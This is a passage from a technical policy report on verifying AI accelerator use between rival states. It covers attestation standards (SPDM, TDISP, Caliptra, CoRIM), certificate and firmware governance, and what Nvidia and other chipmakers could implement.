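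The accelerator reports must be fresh too. In Intel's sequence, the host's security manager collects the measurements when it opens the SPDM session, which may be weeks before the inspectorate asks. The specification should require the security manager to request new signed measurements with a nonce derived from n.

D shows that the virtual machine had the eight reports, but not that the eight accelerators are attached to it. An operator could write a virtual machine that collects good reports from one server and runs its work on another. The inspectorate can rule this out only if it knows that the virtual machine's code takes reports only from interfaces the virtual machine has accepted through TDISP. The processor's measurement of that code is therefore the most important part of the combined report.

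TDISP was designed for commercial clouds, where the customer supplies the virtual machine and wants protection from the operator. But a state may be both operator and customer of its own data centre, and TDISP would then protect whatever software the state chose to run. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the code that checks the accelerators and loads the job.

Each processor maker still uses its own format for the processor's report. Intel's report contains one measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents and four registers that the virtual machine can extend as it runs, while AMD's contains a single launch measurement. Intel signs with ECDSA on the P-256 curve and AMD on P-384, and neither appears to offer SM2. SPDM does not standardize these reports, because TDISP uses it to query the device and leaves the host's report to the processor maker. The protected environments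 also differ, and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, notes that their features vary even between processors from the same vendor.

An accelerator may also want to check the host before accepting its commands, but a security manager written in software may have no certificate of its own. Intel suggests either a certificate based on the processor's report, which it calls "non-standardized", or a second authentication step that each maker designs for itself.

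A common specification could keep these formats and define a short list of facts that every processor report must supply, such as the virtual machine's initial measurement, the version of the processor's security firmware, whether debugging is on, and the 64 bytes of chosen data. Each maker would publish a mapping from its own fields to this list. The verifier would still need code for every format, but the rules for accepting a report would be the same.

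### The Confidential Computing Consortium

The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project, promotes trusted execution environments and hosts open-source software for them. One of its projects, SPDM Tools, implements SPDM, IDE key management and TDISP in Rust. Another, Veraison, provides components for building a verifier. The consortium's special interest group on attestation works on how different trusted execution environments can interoperate.

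Chinese firms have belonged to the Confidential Computing Consortium since it was formed. The Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) lists Alibaba and Huawei among the premier members, with Arm, Google Cloud, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent joined as general members. In June 2026 the consortium's *Leadership* page listed representatives of Huawei and TikTok, which ByteDance created, on the governing board, alongside those of AMD, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Alibaba had no representative on the board. Huawei also had a representative on the technical council, which an Nvidia engineer chaired.

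Premier membership costs $60,000 a year and includes a vote on both bodies, while approved non-profits and government entities can join free as associates. More than 40 organisations are members, and all members must also join the Linux Foundation.

The consortium says it "does not publish standards specifications" and leaves them to groups such as the Trusted Computing Group and the IETF, so a drafter would publish a chip specification elsewhere. Its home page is less clear, since it attributes "specifications" to the interest groups and mentions attestation specifications that the consortium maintains. But every project listed there is software, and none defines what a chipmaker must build. The consortium would be more useful as the host of an open verifier that American and Chinese engineers could both inspect. It also has a group that advises regulators and standards bodies.

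The Confidential Computing Consortium says that anyone relying on a trusted execution environment must trust at least two parties, the hardware maker and whoever is responsible for the code inside. For a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia accelerators, the minimum is three, because there are two hardware makers. Combining servers into a cluster increases the number of attestation reports without necessarily adding parties to trust.

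### A job on 1,024 accelerators

Consider a training job on 1,024 accelerators in servers of eight. That makes 128 servers, and in the simplest arrangement each runs one protected virtual machine that controls all eight accelerators:

| Item | Per server | Whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator reports | 8 | 1,024 |
| Processor reports | 1 | 128 |
| Total reports | 9 | 1,152 |
| PCIe links with IDE keys | 8 | 1,024 |

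If each accelerator has its own network card and the cards handle unencrypted data, the inspectorate needs another 1,024 reports, for 2,176 in all. If the virtual machines encrypt the data first, the inspectorate does not have to trust the cards. Rival states that want both cryptographic suites would need 2,048 SPDM runs for the accelerators alone, plus a second signature from each processor.

The volume of data is manageable. The keys and signatures for 1,024 accelerator reports total about 27 megabytes, even with the largest ML-DSA signatures and a chain of three certificates per report.

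A pile of 1,152 valid reports does not yet describe a job, however. They might come from 128 servers that have nothing to do with each other. The virtual machines therefore need a shared job list, J, containing the serial numbers of the 1,024 accelerators, a public key for each of the 128 virtual machines, and a hash of the training program. Each virtual machine creates its own key pair when it starts, and the private key never leaves its protected memory. Server i then puts this value in its processor's report:

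Dᵢ = SHA-512(n ‖ SHA-384(J) ‖ Rᵢ₁ ‖ … ‖ Rᵢ₈)

The inspectorate checks that all 128 processor reports refer to the same J, that each accelerator appears exactly once, and that the virtual machines run the agreed code. That code must accept connections only from machines whose keys are in J and load only the program whose hash is also in J. The public keys link the servers to each other, the IDE keys link each server to its accelerators, and the shared hash links all the reports to one job.

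Servers fail during long training runs, so the operator will have to replace some. Each new version of J should contain the hash of the previous one, and the replacement server should report before it joins. The inspectorate can then follow the job from start to finish without requiring all 128 servers to report again after every failure.

The list covers only the chips that the operator declares. An operator could train a model on undeclared accelerators and then load it into this job as the starting point. To detect that, the inspectorate needs a log of the data entering the job, or a device that records traffic at the edge of the cluster.

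### Links between accelerators

Accelerators in a large job also exchange data directly, often over links much faster than PCIe, such as Nvidia's proprietary NVLink. TDISP does not cover this traffic, because it locks the settings of a PCIe interface and IDE encrypts PCIe packets, while a direct link has its own packets, addresses and keys. TDISP has an optional command for setting up an encrypted stream between two devices, but only over PCIe. An interface can therefore be in RUN, with every locked setting unchanged, while its accelerator sends data over another link to a chip that is not in J.

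A maker can protect such a link in its own way, and the accelerator's firmware measurement may cover the code that does so. The inspectorate would then have to learn how each maker's link works. Even the CXL standard, which runs over the same physical connection as PCIe, needed a separate security protocol, introduced in version 3.1. The CXL Consortium's *Compliance Chapter Updates for TSP* (2024) describes tests for that protocol, including for memory attached to the processor.

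UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, can connect up to 1,024 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *UALink has Nvidia's NVLink in the crosshairs*, so the entire example job could fit in one group. Its designers first left security to higher layers, then added it starting with draft 0.7, according to Synopsys' *Securing UALink*. Synopsys says that version 1.0 of UALink 200 makes encryption mandatory and authentication optional. The UALink white paper, quoted in GIXtools' *UALink releases inaugural GPU interconnect specification*, describes what the security feature does "when enabled", which suggests that an operator can turn it off.

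A governance profile should make UALink's optional authentication compulsory. Commercial customers mainly want secrecy, but an inspectorate cares more about whether the data is genuine. UALink's encryption uses AES-GCM, which combines the data p with a secret stream of bits k to give c = p ⊕ k, where ⊕ flips each bit of p that lines up with a 1 in k. An attacker who knows p can, without the key, replace c with c ⊕ p ⊕ p′, which the receiver will decrypt as different data p′. An authentication tag would expose the change, but without one an operator who knows its own training data could insert results from undeclared chips.

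Ultra Ethernet is a newer open standard for traffic between servers in AI networks. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) describes "secure domains", groups of network endpoints that share one secret key. The default is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key and a 16-byte authentication tag, and the designers intended it to work alongside TDISP. Sharing a key is practical because 1,024 endpoints form 523,776 pairs, and a separate key for each pair would be hard to manage. But anyone who extracts the key from one endpoint can probably read the whole group's traffic and impersonate other members, so the software that hands out the key should give it only to machines in J.

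China's main open candidate is Huawei's UnifiedBus, or Lingqu, which connects processors, accelerators, memory and storage in large systems called SuperPoDs. Version 2.0.1 came out on 30 May 2026 and supports processors and accelerators from other makers, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification*. *OpenURMA* (2026), an independent open implementation of the protocol, shows that outsiders can build on it.

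UnifiedBus's requirements for encryption and attestation are less clear. Huawei's *UnifiedBus™ (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025) has chapters on memory, communication, storage and virtual machines, but none on security. Rules for encrypting links and authenticating devices would belong in the separate base specification, so their absence here doesn't show that the bus lacks protection. A drafter would need to check that specification for the algorithms, the device identity and any signed report.

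UnifiedBus would also complicate the job list. Huawei describes software that moves rarely used data from a virtual machine to spare memory on another server, and can combine several servers' memory into a virtual machine with more than 3 terabytes of memory. A server might therefore hold part of the job's model without running any of the job's code, and J would have to include that server too. TDISP assumes that a host controls a device, whereas UnifiedBus treats processors and accelerators as peers, so a profile for such a system would have to specify which component may lock another's settings.

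For all of these links, a governance profile could use the device-specific field in TDISP's existing interface report. Each accelerator would list its active direct links, the identity of the chip at the other end of each, and whether encryption and authentication are on. The inspectorate could then compare the reports from both ends. Any link to 7042 that accelerator 7041 reports should also appear in 7042's report, and any link to a serial number outside J would need an explanation.

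## Deciding who vouches for keys and firmware

An inspectorate could check all 1,152 reports from the example cluster and still depend on the honesty of the two or three companies that certify the keys and publish the reference values. If State B can give orders to one of them, it can get a certificate for a chip that does not exist.

### From the factory to revocation

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that makers can build into larger chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes each step in the life of a version 2.1 identity key, so readers can see where a maker could cheat.

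The chip calculates its private key from a secret random number. Caliptra allows this number to come from the chip's own generator, an outside machine, or both combined. The factory then burns the number, in disguised form, into fuses that nobody can reset. If an outside machine supplied the number, the maker may have kept a copy and could produce the same private key on an ordinary computer. The chip's own generator is safer, provided the maker has not rigged it.

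Next, the chip sends out its public key in a certificate signing request. A certificate authority, the system that signs certificates, uses the request to issue the chip's device certificate. For Caliptra, the authority belongs to the chip's maker and is connected to the production line. A thief on the line could substitute a request containing a key from their own laptop, and the authority would then certify the laptop as a chip. Caliptra 2.0 protects requests against such tampering, but a dishonest maker can still sign the laptop's key directly, and a state can order a maker to do so. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* excludes the security of factory signing systems from its scope.

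The device certificate lasts until the end of the year 9999. State B could use a second certificate with the same serial number to hide altered firmware. If it had loaded such firmware on accelerator 7041, a laptop with its own certificate for "7041" could answer the inspectorate with the measurements it expects. A certificate with an unused serial number would create a phantom accelerator, and State B could attribute its permitted work to phantoms while its real accelerators did something else.

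Each time the chip starts, it signs certificates for further keys, one for each layer of firmware. These certificates add no protection against a fake device, because anyone who holds the identity key can sign them too.

The last step is revocation, which withdraws a certificate before it expires. CHIPS Alliance recommends that makers run an online service that tells verifiers whether a certificate is still valid. A maker under State B's control could keep a stolen key valid. If State A controlled the maker, it could have the maker revoke the certificates of State B's chips and then accuse State B of running uncertified hardware.

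### Four ways to share the job

One remedy is for both states to endorse each key. State A would sign a second certificate for every accelerator that State B declares, and verifiers would require both certificates, so State B could no longer create a false device alone. Caliptra already lets a buyer endorse a chip's key with its own certificate authority, and the inspectorate would take the buyer's role. State A would gain nothing by signing requests sent by email, so an inspector would have to connect to each accelerator and confirm that it holds the key. At ten minutes each, 1,024 accelerators would take one inspector about 171 hours. State A could also obstruct State B by refusing to sign, so the agreement would need a deadline for signing.

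A neutral certificate authority, perhaps run by an international body, would replace the chip makers' own authorities. Neither state would then have to ask its rival for a signature. However, the authority would need staff in American and Chinese chip factories, or it would have to rely on what the makers told it. Its host country could pressure it, and a thief who stole its key could certify fake devices for both sides.

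Public append-only logs expose false certificates but do not prevent them. The web adopted such logs after intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google's sites in 2011 and the public did not learn of them for weeks. A log hashes its entries in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one top hash remains, so changing any old entry changes the top hash. To prove that one of N certificates is in the log, the operator supplies about log₂ N hashes. If the log held one certificate for each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips, a proof would need 25 hashes, or 800 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

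Verifiers would reject any certificate without this proof, so State B would have to publish its second certificate for 7041 in the log, where anyone could notice the duplicate. The two states should each keep a copy of the log and compare top hashes, because otherwise the operator could show them different logs. Phantoms with unused serial numbers are harder to spot. To find them, the states would have to compare the number of certificates with factory output or a registry of chips.

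Logs need no site visits and little computing, but they reveal how many chips a maker produces. The IRTF, a research body that works alongside the IETF, considers device certificates safe to disclose, apart from privacy concerns, but makers and governments may still regard production figures as secret. Firmware should be logged too, so that a maker could not sign a special version for State B without publishing its hash.

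The fourth remedy is to add a key after delivery. Caliptra has two empty 16-byte slots in its fuses, and the chip combines their contents with the factory secret to make a second identity key. An inspector could fill a slot with a random number unknown to the maker and register the new public key with both states. Even with a copy of the factory secret, the maker could not calculate the new private key. The inspector must connect directly to the chip, because someone with the factory secret could fake a second identity over a network. The server must not see the random number either, or State B could pass it to the maker. A second-hand chip may have no empty slots left.

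Logs are the best place to start because they cover every chip at low cost. At declared training sites, inspectors could add a key and endorse it in the same visit. A neutral authority seems to add the least relative to its political difficulty. None of the four options helps if the maker has designed the chip to leak its keys, since even a new key would leak.

### Standard formats for reports and approvals

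If several parties share the maker's job, they need a common way to record who has approved what. The IETF's remote attestation architecture, RATS (RFC 9334, 2023), separates the endorser, who vouches for a device, from the reference value provider, who publishes the expected measurements. A maker usually does both, but it does not have to. For example, State A's inspectorate could endorse State B's accelerators while a joint laboratory published the reference values.

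The device's report can be an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a format the IETF published as RFC 9711 in 2025. An EAT is a signed list of claims with standard names, such as the verifier's nonce, a unique device identifier, the number of restarts and the debug state. One token can contain others, so a server could include its eight accelerators' reports in its own. EAT could therefore hold the common list of facts that Intel's and AMD's processor reports need. Most EAT claims are optional, so a governance profile would have to specify which are compulsory.

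Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, define a matching format, CoRIM, for endorsements and reference values. A manifest for a firmware update might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Component | Compute counter in one accelerator model |
| Expected hashes | SHA-384(f) and SM3(f) |
| Minimum security version | 7 |
| Period of validity | 1 to 31 March |
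| Signatures | Maker, State A and State B |

The party that creates a CoRIM must sign it, and other authorities may sign the same contents. The verifier records which authority made each claim, so State A could set its verifier to accept only reference values that State A has signed. CoRIM identifies signature algorithms by number, so the drafter should check that the relevant registry has a number for SM2.

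CoRIM is nearly complete but is not yet a standard. Birkholz and colleagues, who include engineers at Nvidia, Arm and Huawei, issued draft 12 on 1 November 2026, and the IETF working group is taking final comments before a wider review. In January, *draft-ietf-rats-corim-09 early Opsdir review* (Fioccola, 2026) raised only minor concerns about an earlier draft. A governance specification could use RATS and EAT now, but it should not require CoRIM until the IETF publishes the final text.

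### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Rivals could also depend less on makers if every maker used the same open root of trust. Auditors would then examine one design instead of a different secret design from each company.

Caliptra takes up less than one square millimetre of a chip. It contains a small processor with permanent start-up code, cryptographic hardware, 32 measurement registers and a vault that stores private keys where software cannot read them. It measures the rest of the chip's firmware and signs the results, including for use in SPDM. Newer versions have an optional subsystem that also handles secure updates and recovery. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, maintains the code.

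OpenTitan began as a complete security chip, and its developers have since added a version that can be built into larger chips. Its backers include Google, the non-profit lowRISC, Western Digital and Giesecke+Devrient, according to heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025). The Taiwanese company Nuvoton manufactures the security chip.

OpenTitan has a clearer record of use. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that the chip had reached commercial production, and in *OpenTitan Ships in Chromebooks*, lowRISC said it expected Google to deploy the chip in data centres later in 2026. According to OpenTitan, the start-up Rivos sent the built-in version for manufacture in October 2025. Caliptra reuses some OpenTitan components. Use in Chromebooks or as a server's security chip doesn't show how well these designs would work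 inside an accelerator, though Caliptra's developers intended it for that kind of chip.

Chinese firms could probably adopt either design legally. Both projects use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and American export rules generally do not cover published source code. The cryptography is a bigger obstacle. Caliptra uses SHA-384 for measurements and ECDSA on the P-384 curve for signatures, to which it can add post-quantum ML-DSA or hash-based LMS signatures. Under its threat model, algorithms without NIST approval are assumed to provide no security at all, which would rule out the Chinese standards SM2 and SM3.

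CHIPS Alliance also wants chipmakers to use its code without modification. A Chinese firm could add SM2 elsewhere on the chip, but the SM2 key would then sit outside the part that everyone has audited. A separate Chinese version of Caliptra would need its own audit. The project would do better to accept SM2 and SM3 as an official option, so that Chinese and American engineers maintain one body of code. It is uncertain whether its American backers would agree.

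### A flaw that every maker shares

Sharing a design also spreads its mistakes to many products. The Trusted Computing Group publishes reference code for the TPM, and many makers copy it into their products. In 2023, researchers at the security company Quarkslab disclosed two flaws in that code.

Some TPM commands begin with a two-byte number giving the length of the encrypted data that follows. If a command has 100 bytes of space, the number takes up two and leaves 98 for the data. The code compared the stated length with the full 100, so an attacker could claim 100 bytes and make the TPM write two bytes past the end. The other flaw let the TPM read two bytes too many. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates security fixes, says in its advisory *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption* that an attacker might be able to run code inside the TPM without the rest of the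 computer detecting it. The attacker could then make the TPM sign false measurements.

The same mistake appeared in products from competing companies. Quarkslab's *Vulnerabilities in the TPM 2.0 reference implementation code* confirmed it in software from Microsoft and VMware, in an open-source TPM and in a Nuvoton chip. Lenovo's *TPM 2.0 Vulnerabilities* called the impact "industry-wide". The danger varied because each company had arranged the memory after the command differently. Microsoft rated the risk low for some of its systems because its engineers had found no reliable way to exploit two bytes.

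The case also supports open code. Quarkslab found the flaws by studying published code and software TPMs, whereas the hardware TPM updates it tried to examine were encrypted. Every maker could then copy one correction to the reference code. If each company had written its own code, it might have produced many different flaws, with fewer people looking for each. One open design therefore seems less risky for a root of trust that rivals must inspect.

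But sharing a design undermines one safeguard that Petrie and Aarne suggested, a majority vote among guarantee processors from three manufacturers. If all three use Caliptra, one flaw could corrupt every result. A system that relies on voting should use at least two independently written designs.

Repairs can also take a long time to reach products. CERT/CC's *Out-of-Bounds read vulnerability in TCG TPM2.0 reference implementation* (2025) covers a later flaw in the same code. CERT/CC notified AMD, Intel, Nvidia and the Chinese company Nations Technologies on 5 February 2025 and published the flaw 125 days later. When it added Infineon's list of repaired products in October, 75 of the 92 companies on its vendor list still had the status "unknown", including Nvidia, Intel, Huawei and Nations Technologies. Their products may not have been vulnerable, but a verifier could not have told from the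 vendor list which chips to trust.

CERT/CC did not tell Huawei about the flaw until 13 June, three days after publication. In a governance system, a delay like that could let one state exploit its rival's chips before the rival knew of the problem. Makers that share a design should hear about flaws on the same day and release their patches together, because attackers can use one company's patch to look for the same flaw in another's product.

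### An urgent update, step by step

Suppose State B's 1,024 accelerators run firmware f1, which both states have approved. A researcher finds that the host can exploit a flaw in f1 to alter the compute counter, and the maker releases a repaired version, f2. If State B installs f2, the firmware hash changes, and every accelerator fails the inspectorate's fourth check. State A cannot tell from the new hash whether f2 repairs the counter or disables it.

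State A could let State B put off updating while State A reviews f2. Companies often delay updates this way, but here the chips' owner is the party most likely to exploit the flaw. Once the flaw is known, a report from f1 is weak evidence about the counter.

State A could instead exclude the accelerators without switching them off. The inspectorate would then disregard their reports and assume they were doing undeclared work full time. Over 30 days, this would add 737,280 unexplained chip-hours, a heavy penalty for installing a security fix.

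The best default is to let State B install f2 immediately and accept its reports provisionally. The periods below are illustrative, and the clock starts when a repair is available:

| Time | Rule |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The maker logs f2's hash and gives both states the code and an explanation of the flaw |
| Days 0–7 | State B installs f2, and State A accepts its reports provisionally |
| Day 7 | State A stops accepting reports from f1, except from listed chips that cannot restart yet |
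| Day 21 | The exceptions end, and State A excludes any chip still running f1 |
| Day 30 | State A approves f2, objects with reasons, or extends its review once by 30 days |
| Day 60 | If State A has not objected, f2 counts as approved |

If State A objects, it excludes chips running f2 until the maker supplies an acceptable version. Treating silence as approval prevents State A from shutting out its rival's accelerators by doing nothing. State B could abuse provisional acceptance by having the maker issue a new "urgent" version every month, so the agreement should cap it, perhaps at 90 days a year for each chip. State A should also keep the provisional reports so it can reassess them if its review finds a problem.

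A CoRIM can carry the time limit in its validity period. If each component is measured separately, State A can also see which parts of the firmware changed and review those first.

### Preventing a return to old firmware

After the update, State B might reinstall f1 to use the flaw again. Caliptra can block this with a security version number in each firmware image. The chip keeps a minimum number in its fuses and won't start firmware with a lower number, even if the signature is valid. Makers cannot lower the minimum. The fuses must allow at least 64 values, enough for 16 years at four increases a year.

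State B should install f2 at once but wait for State A to approve it before raising the minimum. If State B raised the minimum earlier and State A then found a back door in f2, the chip would have no acceptable firmware to run.

During the review, State B could still switch back to f1 between inspections. Caliptra keeps a cumulative measurement of every version of its own firmware that has run since the last full restart, so a verifier can detect a brief switch. A full restart clears this record, but the restart count in the accelerator's signed record G would reveal the restart. Caliptra also lets a maker turn off rollback protection, but the chip includes this setting in its measurements, so a verifier can reject any chip without the protection.

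Caliptra can also require its firmware to carry a second signature from the chip's owner, and the inspectorate could hold the owner's key. But State A could then block urgent repairs, as it could with any update that both rivals must sign, so the timetable above seems safer.

### When to revoke a key

Bad firmware is only one reason to withdraw trust. The response should depend on what has failed:

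| Failure | What verifiers stop accepting | How the chips can return |
|---|---|---|
| Someone extracts one chip's key | That chip's key | An inspector fills an unused fuse slot to create a new key |
| Someone steals a maker's certificate key | Certificates logged after the theft | Inspectors check the affected chips and endorse their keys |
| Someone steals a firmware-signing key | Firmware that relies on that key | The maker signs with a reserve key and blocks the stolen one in the fuses |
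| Researchers find a flaw in the permanent start-up code | Reports from every chip with that code | No update can repair them |

Logs are especially useful when someone steals a certificate key. Without a dated record, verifiers could not tell the maker's earlier certificates from the thief's and might have to reject every chip the maker had sold. Both states should also keep their own lists of accepted keys, so neither depends on a maker's revocation service. Caliptra has room for four ECDSA firmware-signing keys, so a maker can replace a stolen one without changing the hardware.

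The most serious flaw would be one in the permanent start-up code, and with a shared design it could affect American and Chinese accelerators at the same time. Both states would have to rely on inspectors and external devices until they replaced the chips. Auditors from both sides should therefore finish examining this code before any maker begins production.

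## What Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Chinese makers could implement

Nvidia could probably offer a signed identity and firmware report under a common specification within a year or two, because its recent data-centre GPUs already have unique keys and report their firmware. Its existing chips could not do everything two rival states would want. AMD, Intel and Hygon have built related functions into processors or other cards, but that is weak evidence of what their accelerators could do.

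| Function | Nvidia Hopper (H100) | Nvidia Blackwell (B200) | AMD Instinct, Intel Gaudi, Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Yes | Unconfirmed | Not checked |
| Unique device key | Yes, in fuses | Yes | Not checked |
| SPDM | Yes; version and algorithms unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not checked |
| TDISP | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not checked |
| Protected execution mode | Yes | Yes | Not checked |
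| Public verifier | Yes, from Nvidia and Intel | Yes, from Nvidia and Intel | Not checked |

"Unconfirmed" means the accounts discussed below do not settle the point. "Not checked" means the makers' own documents have not yet been searched for this comparison, so the function may well exist.

### How the H100 proves its identity

Nvidia has published little about the security engines inside its GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the design by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and an H100 and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. They describe three small processors on the chip:

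- The Foundation Security Processor starts early, through a secure boot. It checks Nvidia's signatures on the GPU's control firmware before launching it.
- The GPU System Processor runs that firmware. It also answers SPDM requests from the driver on the host, and the two agree on a secret from which they derive their encryption keys.
- The Secure Processor appears to be the only part that can read the identity key, which Nvidia burns into fuses when it makes the chip. A key derived from the chip's built-in identities signs the attestation.

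A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the report of signed measurements, which covers the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The driver requests these measurements through DMTF's libspdm code. A developer who had read the source code still had to ask what the measurements meant, which is a good argument for a common specification.

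Nvidia has published the code of its kernel driver and its attestation tools, but most of the protected mode is closed. Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor produces the attestation, because an Nvidia talk and the patents name different ones. They argue that this doesn't affect security, because the customer has to trust both processors. It would matter to a rival state's inspectors, who would want to audit the code. Nvidia's threat model also excludes attackers who open the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which a rival state might well do.

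The H100's protected mode works only with a host processor that can protect a virtual machine, such as Intel's or AMD's. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the minimum firmware for this mode on the H100 and H200, and on the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. An inspectorate could therefore, in principle, request the same kind of report from Nvidia chips in China. In the mode the notes describe, each virtual machine gets one GPU, and encrypted data passes through a staging area in memory that TDISP would make unnecessary.

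Blackwell extends the protection to clusters. Its protected mode encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs as well as the PCIe link, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). TDISP does not cover NVLink, so Nvidia uses its own format there.

A company other than the chip's maker can already run the verifier. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs together with the host's protected virtual machine. Intel still has to rely on Nvidia's certificates, so Nvidia remains the endorser.

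### Nvidia's network cards and switches

Nvidia documents its network devices more fully than its GPUs. Nvidia (2025) lists SPDM 1.1 support for the network devices, including certificates, challenges and signed measurements. A governance profile would make these three functions compulsory. The only algorithms it lists are SHA-384 and ECDSA on the P-384 curve. SPDM added the Chinese algorithms SM2 and SM3 in version 1.2, so a card limited to 1.1 has no standard way to support them.

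Newer firmware may not have this limit. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* refers to SPDM 1.2 and later versions for its ConnectX-8 card, and the card's firmware measurements use SHA-512. The same document shows that measurement 18 changed meaning between versions of the card's measurement list. It holds a set of device identifiers in version 1.1.0, is reserved in 1.2.0, and holds the minimum security versions of the firmware in 1.3.0. A common specification should never reuse a measurement number for a different purpose.

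The GB200 switch system has the most complete remote attestation procedure. Nvidia lets a verifier send its request to the system's management controller through Redfish, DMTF's open interface for managing servers. The controller collects signed SPDM measurements from the components and returns them. Another maker could copy this, because Redfish and SPDM are both public standards. For governance, an inspectorate would always have to supply its own nonce, because the controller generates one if someone uses Nvidia's own command interface without supplying it.

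The security chips in this system carry certificates that chain to an Nvidia root, and Nvidia does not support alternatives (Nvidia, 2026). A second state could still endorse a component's key by issuing a certificate that is stored elsewhere.

### AMD, Intel and the Chinese makers

AMD's Alveo accelerator cards support only part of SPDM. *SPDM Attestation*, from Xilinx, which AMD bought in 2022, lists the three set-up commands, GET_MEASUREMENTS and a command for retrying a slow request. It lists no command for fetching a certificate or issuing a challenge, so a verifier could not use the listed commands to trace a card's key back to its maker. AMD has more relevant experience with its server processors and with Caliptra. The Instinct GPUs may use some of this work, but a drafter would need AMD's own documents to find out.

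Intel has also built the host's side of TDISP and a verifier for Nvidia's GPUs, but neither is evidence of what a Gaudi accelerator can sign. If Hygon's accelerators have a secure processor like the one in its CPUs, they may be closer to supporting both cryptographic suites than anything from Nvidia. Huawei's engineers help write CoRIM, the IETF's format for reference values, so the company at least knows the standards. There is no comparable evidence for Cambricon.

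The drafter should ask all five companies the same questions. Which code runs first, and can anyone change it? Where is the private key, and which algorithm does it use? Does the accelerator sign measurements when its protected mode is off? Can a customer choose the verifier?

All of these companies could probably build the core functions into a future chip, and they could start from Caliptra and libspdm instead of designing everything themselves. Chinese makers, however, have less manufacturing capacity to spare. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports industry estimates that only about 40% of the advanced chips made in China with older tools are usable, compared with the usual 80%. Huawei could still add a small security block, but the low yield would make test runs and a redesign more expensive.

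### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells the idea of checking chips remotely, as a service for managing data centres. It announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers install themselves, and later released it as Fleet Intelligence, free of charge. Nvidia describes how it works:

1. The operator installs a program, called an agent, on each server and enrols it with Nvidia's cloud service.
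2. The agent reads data such as power use, temperature, utilisation and errors. It cannot change the server's settings.
3. Once a day, or on request, the agent asks each GPU for signed firmware measurements.
4. Nvidia's verification service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates with each firmware build, and returns a pass or a fail.
5. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download them in a report.

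Steps 3 and 4 work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Hopper GPUs get the monitoring without the firmware check, although an H100 can sign a report in protected mode. According to Nvidia's installation notes, the agent's firmware check is for systems outside protected mode. This is useful for governance because an operator could prove which firmware a GPU is running without turning on protected mode.

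It is less clear how the software finds a GPU's location. In December 2025 an Nvidia official said the software would estimate it from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. But Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* tells operators to assign machines by hand to "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, and does not describe a delay measurement. Nvidia may have an undocumented one, but the location in the guide is only the operator's claim. Without the servers' positions and the time limit, nobody outside Nvidia can calculate how far away a GPU might be.

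On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia said customers could use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency (Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the requirement as applying to some overseas providers. Earlier that month, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

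For comparison, 100,000 GPUs would be about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Nvidia also does not automatically receive location data from every customer, as Tom's Hardware notes, and it has not disclosed penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. An operator could hide a server by leaving it out of Fleet Intelligence. Because Nvidia describes a GPU signature only for the firmware measurements, a dishonest operator might also be able to alter the utilisation figures on the host. Fleet Intelligence therefore falls short of usage metering.

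Another maker could copy the less sensitive parts:

| Part | What is open | What another maker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Source code under the Apache 2.0 licence | Reuse it and replace the parts specific to Nvidia |
| Output | Common formats such as JSON, CSV and OpenTelemetry | Use the same formats |
| Data collection | Nvidia calls the tool open source, but the agent needs a package labelled "proprietary" | Supply its own |
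| Firmware check | Open tools for requesting a report; most GPU code is closed | Build an SPDM report of its own |
| Verifier and reference values | Nvidia runs the service and issues the values | Run its own, or give the values to a shared verifier |
| Location by delay | No published method | Start from public research |

Nvidia (2026) built the agent on gpud, an open-source monitor, so copying the agent would not be unusual. The agent can also save data to local files or send it to any compatible server. A common specification could add a standard message for the signed report and let the operator name the verifier. Nvidia's network division already works partly this way. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how Nvidia acts as endorser and publishes reference values so that others can build verifiers.

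### Firmware, keys or silicon

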